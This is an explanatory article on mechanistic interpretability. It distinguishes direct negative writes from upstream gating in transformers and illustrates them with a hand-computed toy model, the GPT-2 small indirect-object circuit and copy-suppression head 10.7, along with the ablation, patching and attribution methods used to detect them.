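# Two forms of suppression in transformers: writing against an output and keeping another component from activating

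## The parts of a transformer and how one can work against another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. Many small parts of the network affect each score. Some raise it, some lower it, and some keep other parts from contributing.

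Suppression here means that one component (the suppressor) reduces the effect of another component or an output (the target). A component is an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron in an MLP layer, or a learned feature (a direction in the network's activations that researchers find by training a second network on them). A suppressor can cancel what the target has written, or it can change the target's input so that the target writes nothing. The distinction matters when testing a model, because researchers can still measure a cancelled output and the output that cancels it, but a component that wrote nothing looks, on that input, like one with no role.

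### The residual stream and the logits

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. If $x_0$ is the embedding and $w_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds, the final stream is just a sum:

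$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c w_c$$

A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, usually after a normalisation step that rescales the vector. It writes to the stream by adding a vector. There is no delete operation, so what one layer adds stays until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this to free up room in the stream.

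At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The logit is the inner product of the token's unembedding vector $u_y$ with the normalised final stream. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself, and researchers often use the difference between two logits.

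### Attention heads

Attention heads move information between token positions. For the stream at position $i$, a head computes

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that turns whatever sits at position $j$ into the vector the head writes.

Elhage and colleagues showed that the two halves of this formula can be cleanly separated. The QK half (for query and key) determines which tokens the head attends to. The head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each position it can attend to, and the better a key matches the query, the larger that position's weight. The OV half (for output and value) determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. An earlier component can therefore change a head's output by altering only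 the query or the keys, which changes where the head attends but not what it would copy from each position. Because the weights always sum to one, a head cannot shut off completely, but its output is small when it attends to positions from which it copies very little.

### MLP neurons and their gates

An MLP layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel at one token position. A plain neuron computes a number $z$, the inner product of the residual stream with its input vector, and applies an activation function to $z$. It then multiplies its output vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. In *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, Rossi (2026) writes the common activation functions as one family, $z \cdot F(z)$, where $F$ is a gate that ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (open).

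| Function | Gate $F(z)$ | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | 0, for every $z \le 0$ |
| GELU | share of a standard normal distribution below $z$ | about −0.17, at $z \approx -0.75$ |
| SiLU (also Swish) | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | about −0.28, at $z \approx -1.28$ |

ReLU is exactly zero for any negative input, but GELU and SiLU give a small negative output when $z$ is slightly negative, because the gate is still partly open. As $z$ becomes more negative, the gate closes faster than the magnitude of $z$ grows, and the output returns towards zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the minimum of SiLU. In a model with either function, a "switched-off" neuron has an activation near zero, and a neuron near the function's minimum subtracts a little of its output vector.

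Most recent open models, the Llama and Gemma families among them, use a neuron with two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out how it works. One vector gives a gate value $x_{\text{gate}}$, the other a linear value $x_{\text{in}}$, and the activation is

$$\text{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}$$

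(Gemma uses GELU instead of SiLU.) When $x_{\text{gate}}$ is strongly positive, the sign of $x_{\text{in}}$ determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. The same neuron can raise a word on one input and lower it on another, so its output weights alone do not show whether it is a suppressor. A weakly negative $x_{\text{gate}}$ reverses the sign, and Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this mattered.

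Gerstner and Schütze compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models. In the early layers, the typical neuron writes roughly along the direction of its linear input vector, while in the last layers it tends to write in the opposite direction. Gerstner and Schütze use the name "depletion neurons" for those that detect a direction and then remove it from the residual stream.

### Two forms of suppression

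For a given input, let $w_s$ be the suppressor's output and $w_t$ the target's output. Let $d_t$ be the target direction, which is either the direction in which the target writes or the unembedding vector of the token it promotes.

A direct negative write is suppression in which the suppressor's output has a negative inner product with the target direction:

$$w_s \cdot d_t < 0$$

Upstream gating is suppression in which the target's output is near zero with the suppressor present and large without it:

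$$\lVert w_t \rVert_{\,s\ \text{present}} \approx 0, \qquad \lVert w_t \rVert_{\,s\ \text{removed}} \gg 0$$

Both kinds of suppressor add a vector to the residual stream, which is all any component can do. They differ in where that vector takes effect, though one vector can act in both places at once. In a direct negative write, the vector is added to the target's output and reduces the total that the unembedding reads. In upstream gating, the vector changes the target's own input, for example by altering a query or closing a neuron's gate.

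The first condition can be checked in a single run of the model. It is weak, because two random vectors have a negative inner product half the time, so the size of the product matters more than its sign. Some negative writes are reactive, meaning their size depends on how much of the target's output the suppressor reads, and they shrink when the target is removed. The second condition compares a run with the suppressor to a run without it, so it can't be checked from the first run alone.

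*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expresses a closely related contrast through effects on the logits. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits after removing a set of components $M$. The effect of component $u$ is $z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$ while a set $S$ is in place, and $z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$ after $S$ is removed. A dormant component has a small effect while $S$ is in place and a large one after $S$ is removed, whereas an irrelevant component has a small effect in both cases.

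### Three basic measurements

Direct logit attribution projects a component's output onto a token's unembedding vector, $u_y \cdot w_c$, to measure how much the component directly raises or lowers that token's logit. Because the final stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits it into contributions from single heads and the single tokens they attend to. These contributions add up to the logit only if the final normalisation's scaling factor is held at its value from the actual run, as in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). With the unembedding vector as the target direction, direct logit attribution is the test for a direct negative write. It misses any effect that travels through later components, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. Many components matter because they shape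 where other heads attend, and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that projecting those components onto the vocabulary picks up a side effect and gives an "illusory" reading.

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else and measures what changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation, which puts in zeros, to be noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant background. They used mean ablation, which puts in the average over a reference set of prompts and so removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. Resample ablation puts in the component's output from a different prompt. Results from single replacements vary a good deal, and McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15. Ablation measures the total effect, including whatever later components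 do in response. In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, because later layers partly made up for the loss, which is called self-repair. One would otherwise expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of input.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving the output of one layer, and pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about the landmark. Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (noising) tests whether the clean activation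 is necessary, while patching from clean into corrupted (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree when either of two components is sufficient alone, because noising only one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary. Path patching is a narrower variant that lets the copied activation reach only chosen receivers, such as the queries of one later head.

### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

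Much of the evidence on suppression comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues tested it on over 100,000 such sentences. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

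"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Three of the groups (duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) detect that "John" has occurred twice and where. The other four matter more for suppression. Descriptions of them usually start from the roles the paper assigned in 2022, though later measurements have revised some of those roles. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

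The name mover heads, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, produce the answer. From the last position, they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by feeding names directly through each head's OV half. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, keep the name movers from attending to "John". These heads attend to the second "John" and write a signal that enters the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched only that path, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and the logit difference fell. The signal carries both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and position has the larger effect. Inverting both parts changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16,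 which means that the model, on average, gave the wrong name the higher logit.

The S-inhibition heads suppress "John" by changing what the name movers read. This fits the definition of gating only loosely, because the name movers keep writing and only stop copying "John". It is easy to mistake for a direct negative write. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, asked to explain the circuit, describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit at the final position. In the 2022 account, these heads act on attention, and the logit of "John" stays low because no name mover copies that name.

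The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, write against an output. They attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the prediction and so limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later gave a fuller account of 10.7 as a head that lowers the logits of words that occur in the text and that earlier layers already predict.

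Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over. Gong and colleagues measured a fall of 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%, which is still small for the loss of the three main heads. Wang and colleagues picked out eight backup heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) using a cut-off that they call arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one writes negatively.

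Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would reward spare capacity. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, since McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without it. The backups also account for only part of the recovery. When the name movers were removed, the negative name movers pushed less hard against "Mary", and head 10.7 began to favour it. The logit difference therefore fell only slightly, both because the backups started to write in favour of "Mary" and because the negative name movers opposed it less.

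## The two forms of suppression in a small worked model

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which components suppress which, so it is hard to tell when a measurement is wrong. The invented model below is small enough to compute by hand. It has a target, B, and a suppressor, A. B reads a quantity $t$, representing the evidence in favour of some token, from the residual stream and can write along that token's output direction $d$. The token's logit is the coefficient on $d$ in the final stream, with no normalisation. In this example, $t = 2$.

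The model comes in four versions, and the logit is 0 in all of them:

- W (fixed write): B writes +2 along $d$. A writes −2 along $d$, whatever B does.
- R (reactive write): B writes +2 along $d$. A sits after B, reads the coefficient on $d$ and writes its negative, which is −2.
- G (gate): A sits before B and writes 3 along a different direction, $s$. B writes $\text{ReLU}(t - s)$ along $d$, which is $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$.
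- N (no role): A writes 3 along $s$, as in G, but B ignores both $t$ and $s$. B's pre-activation is −1 on every input, so it writes 0.

W and R are direct negative writes, G is upstream gating, and N contains no suppression at all.

| Measurement | W | R | G | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's output | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A's direct logit attribution | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, intact model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
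| Logit without A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit without B | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit without both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate of removing A | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with A at half strength | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing a component here means setting its output to zero. The interaction is the intact logit, minus the logit without A, minus the logit without B, plus the logit without both. The gradient estimate, known as attribution patching, avoids running the model again. It multiplies the change in A's output by the slope of the logit with respect to that output, computed in the intact model.

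### Removing A, B or both

Removing A raises the logit from 0 to 2 in W, R and G and leaves it at 0 in N. The test detects all three suppressors. Because the increase is the same for each, a result like this supports the claim that A suppresses something but doesn't show how.

The result also depends on what replaces A's output. In W, A writes −2 on every input, so its average output is −2 and mean ablation would change nothing. The logit would stay at 0, and A would appear to have no effect. The same happens in G if A writes 3 on every prompt. If A writes 3 on one prompt in ten and nothing on the others, its average is 0.3, and mean ablation lets B write 1.7. Zero ablation reveals A's suppression in each of these cases, though in a real model it adds the noise that led Wang and colleagues to prefer mean ablation.

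Removing B distinguishes W from R and G. In W, A still writes −2 with nothing left to cancel, so the logit falls to −2. In R, B was active, but removing it also removes A's write, so the logit stays at 0. The logit also stays at 0 in G, because B was already writing nothing.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the copy suppression head, behaves like A in version R, because ablating an overconfident copying head leaves 10.7 with nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this. Removing only the copying head would change the output slightly, and someone might conclude that the head did little, even though it wrote a good deal and 10.7 wrote against it.

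The interaction is 0 in W because the effects of A and B add up. It is −2 in both R and G, so it distinguishes a fixed write from the other two kinds of suppression, but not a reactive write from a gate. The sign depends on a paper's convention. Gong and colleagues count each effect as the loss that a removal causes, and so does *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). Their formulas give +2 for the same four runs. Under that convention, the interaction is the amount by which B's effect grows once A is removed. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the same sign can come from quite different relationships between heads.

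A single interaction score can obscure even more with three components. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) studied an output that is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1, so predicting it requires all three bits. They proved that one family of pairwise scores gives every pair zero, while another gives every pair plus or minus 1/4, a value that conflates different kinds of cooperation.

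Some algebra shows why further ablations cannot help with R and G. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of A's output and $\beta$ the strength of B's, with 1 for intact and 0 for removed. The logits are

$$\text{R: } 2\beta(1-\alpha) \qquad\qquad \text{G: } \beta \cdot \max(0,\; 2-3\alpha)$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each 0 or 1, the two formulas give the same four values. They differ only at intermediate strengths, which full removal does not test.

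The quickest way to tell R from G is to look at what the components write. In R, B writes 2 and A has a direct attribution of −2, whereas in G both numbers are 0. The two kinds of measurement can also be combined. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. The difference is the effect of the rest of the model's response. Removing B in R gives 0 − (−2) = 2, the size of the write that A withdrew. Removing A gives 2 − 2 = 0 in R and 2 − 0 = 2 in G. The 2 in G comes from B becoming active, so "repair" is a poor name for it. So if removing a suspected suppressor changes the logit by much more than the suppressor's own direct effect, some other component has changed what it writes.

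### Why a closed gate looks like absence

In the intact model, B has a pre-activation of −1 in both G and N. In both versions, its output is 0, the slope of the logit with respect to its pre-activation is 0, and removing it changes nothing. No score built from these numbers can distinguish G from N. Gong and colleagues proved the general point with a similar small construction. The statement that B "has no effect on this input" would be true of both versions, but it would not show whether the model contains a mechanism that A is keeping from activating.

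B's weights do differ between G and N. In G, it reads $t$ with weight +1 and $s$ with weight −1, while in N both weights are 0. In a trained model, though, a neuron's input vector almost never has an inner product of exactly zero with anything, so weights are more useful for finding candidates than for confirming them.

Changing the input can also separate the versions, because they all have a logit of 0 only for particular values of $t$. With $t = 4$, the logit is 2 in W, since A still subtracts only 2. In R it is 0, because A subtracts whatever B writes. In G the evidence exceeds A's signal, so the gate opens and B writes 1. In N the logit is still 0. With $t = 1$, G and N both have a logit of 0. A search over inputs can therefore show that a gated component exists if it happens to find strong enough evidence, but failing to find such an input does little to show that there is no gated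 component.

### Gradient estimates and the threshold

Attribution patching is popular because it is cheap. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, whereas exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each. The formula is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a L \cdot \delta$$

where $a$ is the component's activation, $\delta$ is the change one would make to it, and $L$ is the logit or another score of the output.

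In W and R, removing A changes its write along $d$ from −2 to 0. The slope of the logit along $d$ is 1, so the estimate is +2, which is correct. In G, removing A lowers $s$ by 3, but B's pre-activation is −1, where ReLU is flat, so the slope and the estimate are both 0, although the true effect is 2. Kramár and colleagues list this as one of two common kinds of false negative: an activation function is flat at the value from one run but not at the value from the other. They saw it most among the queries and keys of attention heads, where an attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The same idea works in G. Recomputing B's ReLU with $s = 0$ gives an output of 2, and the slope from there to the logit is 1, so the estimate becomes +2.

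Their other kind of false negative affects the target of a reactive write. Suppose that A in version R cancels only 90% of what B writes. Removing B then has a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +1.8, because A stops subtracting, so the total is −0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving +1.98, the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking A's layer removes the indirect effect, so that estimate is B's direct effect of −2.

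A more general fix is to measure the slope at several points between the intact value and the new one. If we remove A in five equal steps in G, A's write at the start of each step is 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. B responds only when A's write is below 2, so only the last three steps count. Each contributes 0.6, which makes the estimate 1.8 instead of 0. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for one connection between components in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path between the two activations, so they proposed a path that bends to avoid such flat stretches.

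In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add a term for the curvature of the output, which requires one more backward pass. This does not help in G, because a ReLU has zero curvature at −1 as well as zero slope. If GELU replaces the ReLU, the gradient estimate of removing A is −0.25, because GELU slopes slightly downwards at −1, while the true effect is +2.11. The estimate has the wrong sign and would make A look like a weak helper. The curvature term adds 1.09 and brings the estimate to 0.84, which has the right sign but is less than half of the true effect. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the curvature term's size to that of the first estimate as a warning signal. They suggest distrusting estimates where this ratio is above 0.3, and here it is about 4.4. Their procedure automatically marks an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, so it would flag A in the ReLU version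 of G for a closer look, along with A in N.

The gradient's failure in G has the same cause as a difference in how the logit responds when A is turned down gradually.

| Strength of A | Logit in W and R | Logit in G |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 2 | 2 |

In W and R the logit is $2 - 2\alpha$, a straight line. In G it stays at 0 until A falls below two thirds of its strength, then climbs faster than in the other two. Weakening A by only a tenth would therefore reveal the negative writes but not the gate. The threshold depends on the evidence, and is one third when $t = 1$. Averaging over many prompts with different amounts of evidence would blur these sharp thresholds into a smooth curve, so it is better to plot the prompts separately first. Gong and colleagues ran a coarser experiment of this kind on GPT-2 small by removing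 more and more of the name movers.

### Patching one path at a time

Ablation changes a component's output for every component that reads it, while path patching changes it only for chosen ones. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for attention heads. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended it to any set of paths. They give each reading component its own copy of the output, so a researcher can replace one copy and leave the others alone.

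B's output in version R has two readers, the logit and A. Let $b_1$ be the copy that goes to the logit and $b_2$ the copy that A reads. A writes $-b_2$, so the logit is

$$b_1 - b_2 = 2 - 2 = 0$$

Ablating B sets both copies to 0, and the logit does not change. Setting only $b_1$ to 0 changes the logit by −2, which is the direct effect of losing B. Setting only $b_2$ to 0 changes it by +2, because A no longer reacts to B. The ordinary ablation combines these two effects, which sum to 0.

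In G, the path we want to patch runs from A through B. We first run the intact model and save every activation. We then recompute B alone, with $s = 0$ instead of 3, which gives an output of 2. We put that output into the intact run, while every other component that reads from A still receives the original 3. The logit rises to 2.

| Path on which the output is set to zero | W | R | G | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
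| A to the logit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B to the logit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B to A to the logit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are the logits after patching. Cutting the direct path from A changes only W and R, and cutting the path through B changes only G. Cutting the path from B to A distinguishes the reactive write from the fixed one. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that two arrangements look identical under ordinary patching. In one, the first component acts on the output through a second. In the other, the first acts on the output directly, while the second reads it and cancels part of the signal. Path patching distinguishes them because only the latter arrangement has a direct connection from the first component to the output.

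Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) ran the B-to-A test on a real four-layer transformer in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. Head 2 in layer 0 writes a vector that stays in the stream until layer 2, where six of the eight heads write against it and together remove about 90% of it. Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from what those six heads copy and changed nothing else. The stream after layer 2 then contained 91% of the early head's output, compared with 12% in the normal run. Most of the removal was therefore a reaction to what the early head had written, as in R, rather than a fixed write that happened to point the other way.

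### What a real model adds

The final normalisation in a real model can make a component look like a suppressor when it suppresses nothing. If we add a third component to version N that always writes 1 along $d$, the final stream has coefficients 2, 3 and 1 on $t$, $s$ and $d$ before normalisation. Dividing by the length of this vector, about 3.74, gives a logit of 0.27. Removing A takes away the 3 along $s$, which reduces the length to 2.24 and raises the logit by two thirds, to 0.45, even though A neither writes along $d$ nor affects B.

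Rushing and Nanda give a formula for this effect. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation, $S'$ the factor after it, and $\Delta DE$ the change in the ablated head's direct effect, then for a head with no other components after it

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

A single head contributes a small part of the stream in a real model, so the ratio $S/S'$ is usually close to 1, but this ratio multiplies the whole logit. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, as much as many reported effects of single heads. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the scaling factor shrank in about 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. The simplest control is to repeat the test with the scaling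 factors fixed at their values from the intact run.

A second complication is that several components often suppress the same target. If version G has two gates that each write 3 along $s$, removing either one leaves B's pre-activation at −1 and the logit at 0, the same result as in N. Removing both lets B write 2. If each gate writes 1.5 instead, removing one raises the logit by 0.5 and removing both raises it by 2, so the separate effects add up to only half of the joint effect. With fixed writes, the separate effects add up to the full joint effect. For example, two components that each write −1 have separate effects of 1 and a joint effect of 2.

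Reactive writes can produce gating among the suppressors. Suppose A₁ follows B and cancels the whole coefficient on $d$, and A₂ comes next and cancels whatever is left. A₂ then reads 0 and writes 0. If A₁ is removed, A₂ reads 2, writes −2, and keeps the logit at 0. By the definitions used here, A₂ is a dormant component and A₁ is its gate, even though both suppress B by writing against it. Finding no effect from removing one suspected suppressor is therefore only weak evidence against it, and it is worth removing similar components together.

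Gates in real models are also often partly open. Suppose A in version G writes only 1 along $s$. B then writes 1, and the logit is 1. Removing A raises the logit to 2, and removing B or both lowers it to 0. As A weakens, the logit follows $2 - \alpha$, a straight line with no threshold, so the gradient estimate of +1 is correct. Now suppose A in version R cancels only half of what B writes. The intact logit is again 1, the same three removals give 2, 0 and 0, and the logit again follows $2 - \alpha$ as A weakens, so the gradual test no longer distinguishes the two versions.

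Partial gating is probably the usual case for attention heads, since the softmax never brings a weight to exactly zero. B can then be detected, because it still writes something and removing it has an effect, though a smaller one than it would have without A. A's direct attribution still distinguishes the two versions, at 0 for the half-open gate and −1 for the half-strength reactive write. Path patching also distinguishes them, since cutting A's direct path to the logit raises the logit from 1 to 2 in the reactive version and leaves it at 1 in the gated one.

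## Finding heads and neurons that write against an output

In the worked model, A's negative write showed up in a single run as a direct attribution of −2. A trained model has hundreds of heads and thousands of neurons, and for any given token many of them have a negative attribution, often a small or accidental one. The search for real suppressors goes in this order:

1. Rank the components by direct logit attribution for the token, averaged over many prompts, and keep the most negative.
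2. Read the sign from the weights. For a head, compute what it writes when it attends to a given token. For a neuron, project its output vector onto the vocabulary.
3. Ablate each candidate and check that the suppressed token's logit rises.
4. Repeat the measurements on ordinary text, and not only on the task where the candidate turned up.

If components are ranked by their attribution to a difference between two logits, a component can score negative just because it raises the logit of the wrong answer, so it is better to compute the attribution for each token separately. It also helps to subtract the average attribution over the vocabulary, since shifting every logit by the same amount does not change the output probabilities. The ranking must also include components with negative attributions. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods that look only for components that help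 with a task can miss the suppressors and so give a wrong account of the model.

The ablation has a similar weakness, because a change in the loss or in a logit difference has several possible explanations. If a head or neuron writes against a token, ablating it should raise that token's own logit.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (L10H7 in much of the literature) first attracted attention on the indirect object task, where it lowers the logit of the right name. McDougall and colleagues asked what it does on the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", and the mechanism has three steps:

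1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", a word already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 reads that prediction at the current position and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that points against the unembedding of "love", which lowers that word's logit.

The model then continues with "war". In a blog post on the same work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that ablating the head makes the model predict "love" instead. The head's write is reactive, like A's in version R of the worked model.

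The evidence from the weights comes from two large matrices, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\, W_{QK}\, E$$

$W_U$ contains the unembedding vectors. $E$ contains each token's embedding after the model's first MLP layer, which is closer than the raw embedding to what later heads read. Each entry of the OV matrix is the change in one token's logit when the head attends to a given token, so the diagonal gives the head's effect on the logit of the token it attends to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Each entry of the QK matrix measures how strongly the head attends to one token when the residual stream contains the prediction of a given token. In 95.7% of rows, the predicted token itself had the highest score.

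GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the QK result could arise because the head matches similar vectors, whether or not they represent predictions. To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues used the vectors in $E$ on the query side as well, in place of the unembedding vectors, and the match was much weaker.

These matrices describe idealised inputs, in which each position carries information about only one token. McDougall and colleagues also studied the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases. They also sampled from the 5% of completions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit to the loss. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were present: a word from the context was among the ten most likely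 predictions before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what head 10.7 does. They used an ablation that deletes everything the head writes except what the hypothesis predicts. At each position, the head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token it attends to. They kept the vectors from the 5% of these tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that position, and replaced the rest with averages. They then projected each remaining vector onto the unembedding of its source token, and kept the projection only if it pointed in the opposite direction to the unembedding.

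To score the result, they measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Let $\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}$ be the average divergence from the intact model under this special ablation, and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ the average when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its mean. The share explained is

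$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%$$

So the 76.9% is a share of divergence, not the share of the head's activations that are copy suppression, and it covers only the direct path to the logits. This restriction matters little for this head. McDougall and colleagues found that ablating the direct path raised the loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03, while ablating all the indirect paths raised it by about 0.002.

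Restricting only which tokens the head may copy from gave 95.2%. Restricting only the direction it writes in gave 81.1%, so most of the missing effect comes from forcing the output onto a single direction per token. The score was higher where the head mattered more, and reached 88.1% in the top 1% of completions. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence gives most weight to tokens that were already likely, and hardly changes when a head affects the probability of an unlikely one. They also checked their results against the loss.

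Their account of the query is weaker than their account of the output. For a long time they believed that the head recognises a predicted word by its unembedding vector, because all their experiments fitted that view. Then they projected the stream that the head reads onto the unembedding vectors of the predicted words, and the head worked much less well. The head must also use other directions, which they could not identify. A weight matrix can show that a head would respond to a certain input without showing that it mainly responds to that input in practice.

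The 39% share of self-repair has its own definition. After ablating name mover heads on the indirect object task, McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference, before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A head's share is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes:

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for the 39%, a figure that belongs to this one task and this one ablation.

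### Other tasks and larger models

Testing on ordinary text also showed that the name "negative name mover" is too narrow. It suggests that the head exists for sentences about people, but the same head also opposes the continuation of repeated sequences, for example by lowering the prediction of "Obama" after a second "Barack". Researchers had called heads that do this anti-induction heads, because they oppose the induction heads that continue such sequences. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models on both behaviours, using sequences of random tokens for the repetition test. Among heads that showed both behaviours, the two scores correlated strongly, and 10.7 had the highest score of any GPT-2 small head on each. A single general rule therefore produces both behaviours, which had looked like separate, special-purpose mechanisms.

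It is less clear why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 moves GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may have formed to keep predictions calibrated. It may also have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads. In either case, a strong negative write doesn't necessarily mean that the model has computed that the token is wrong.

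The evidence is less clear in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most in the QK test were among the three most negative heads on the indirect object task. EleutherAI's open Pythia models contain weaker cases, although they use separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout. In larger models, McDougall and colleagues found no other head as clear as 10.7 when they projected outputs onto the unembedding directions. They did keep finding heads in Llama models whose OV matrices mostly reverse what they read. They take this to suggest that larger models also have suppressing heads, but that these rely on directions other than the unembedding vectors. Failing to find a head like 10.7 in a current model is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model has no suppressing heads.

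### Suppression neurons

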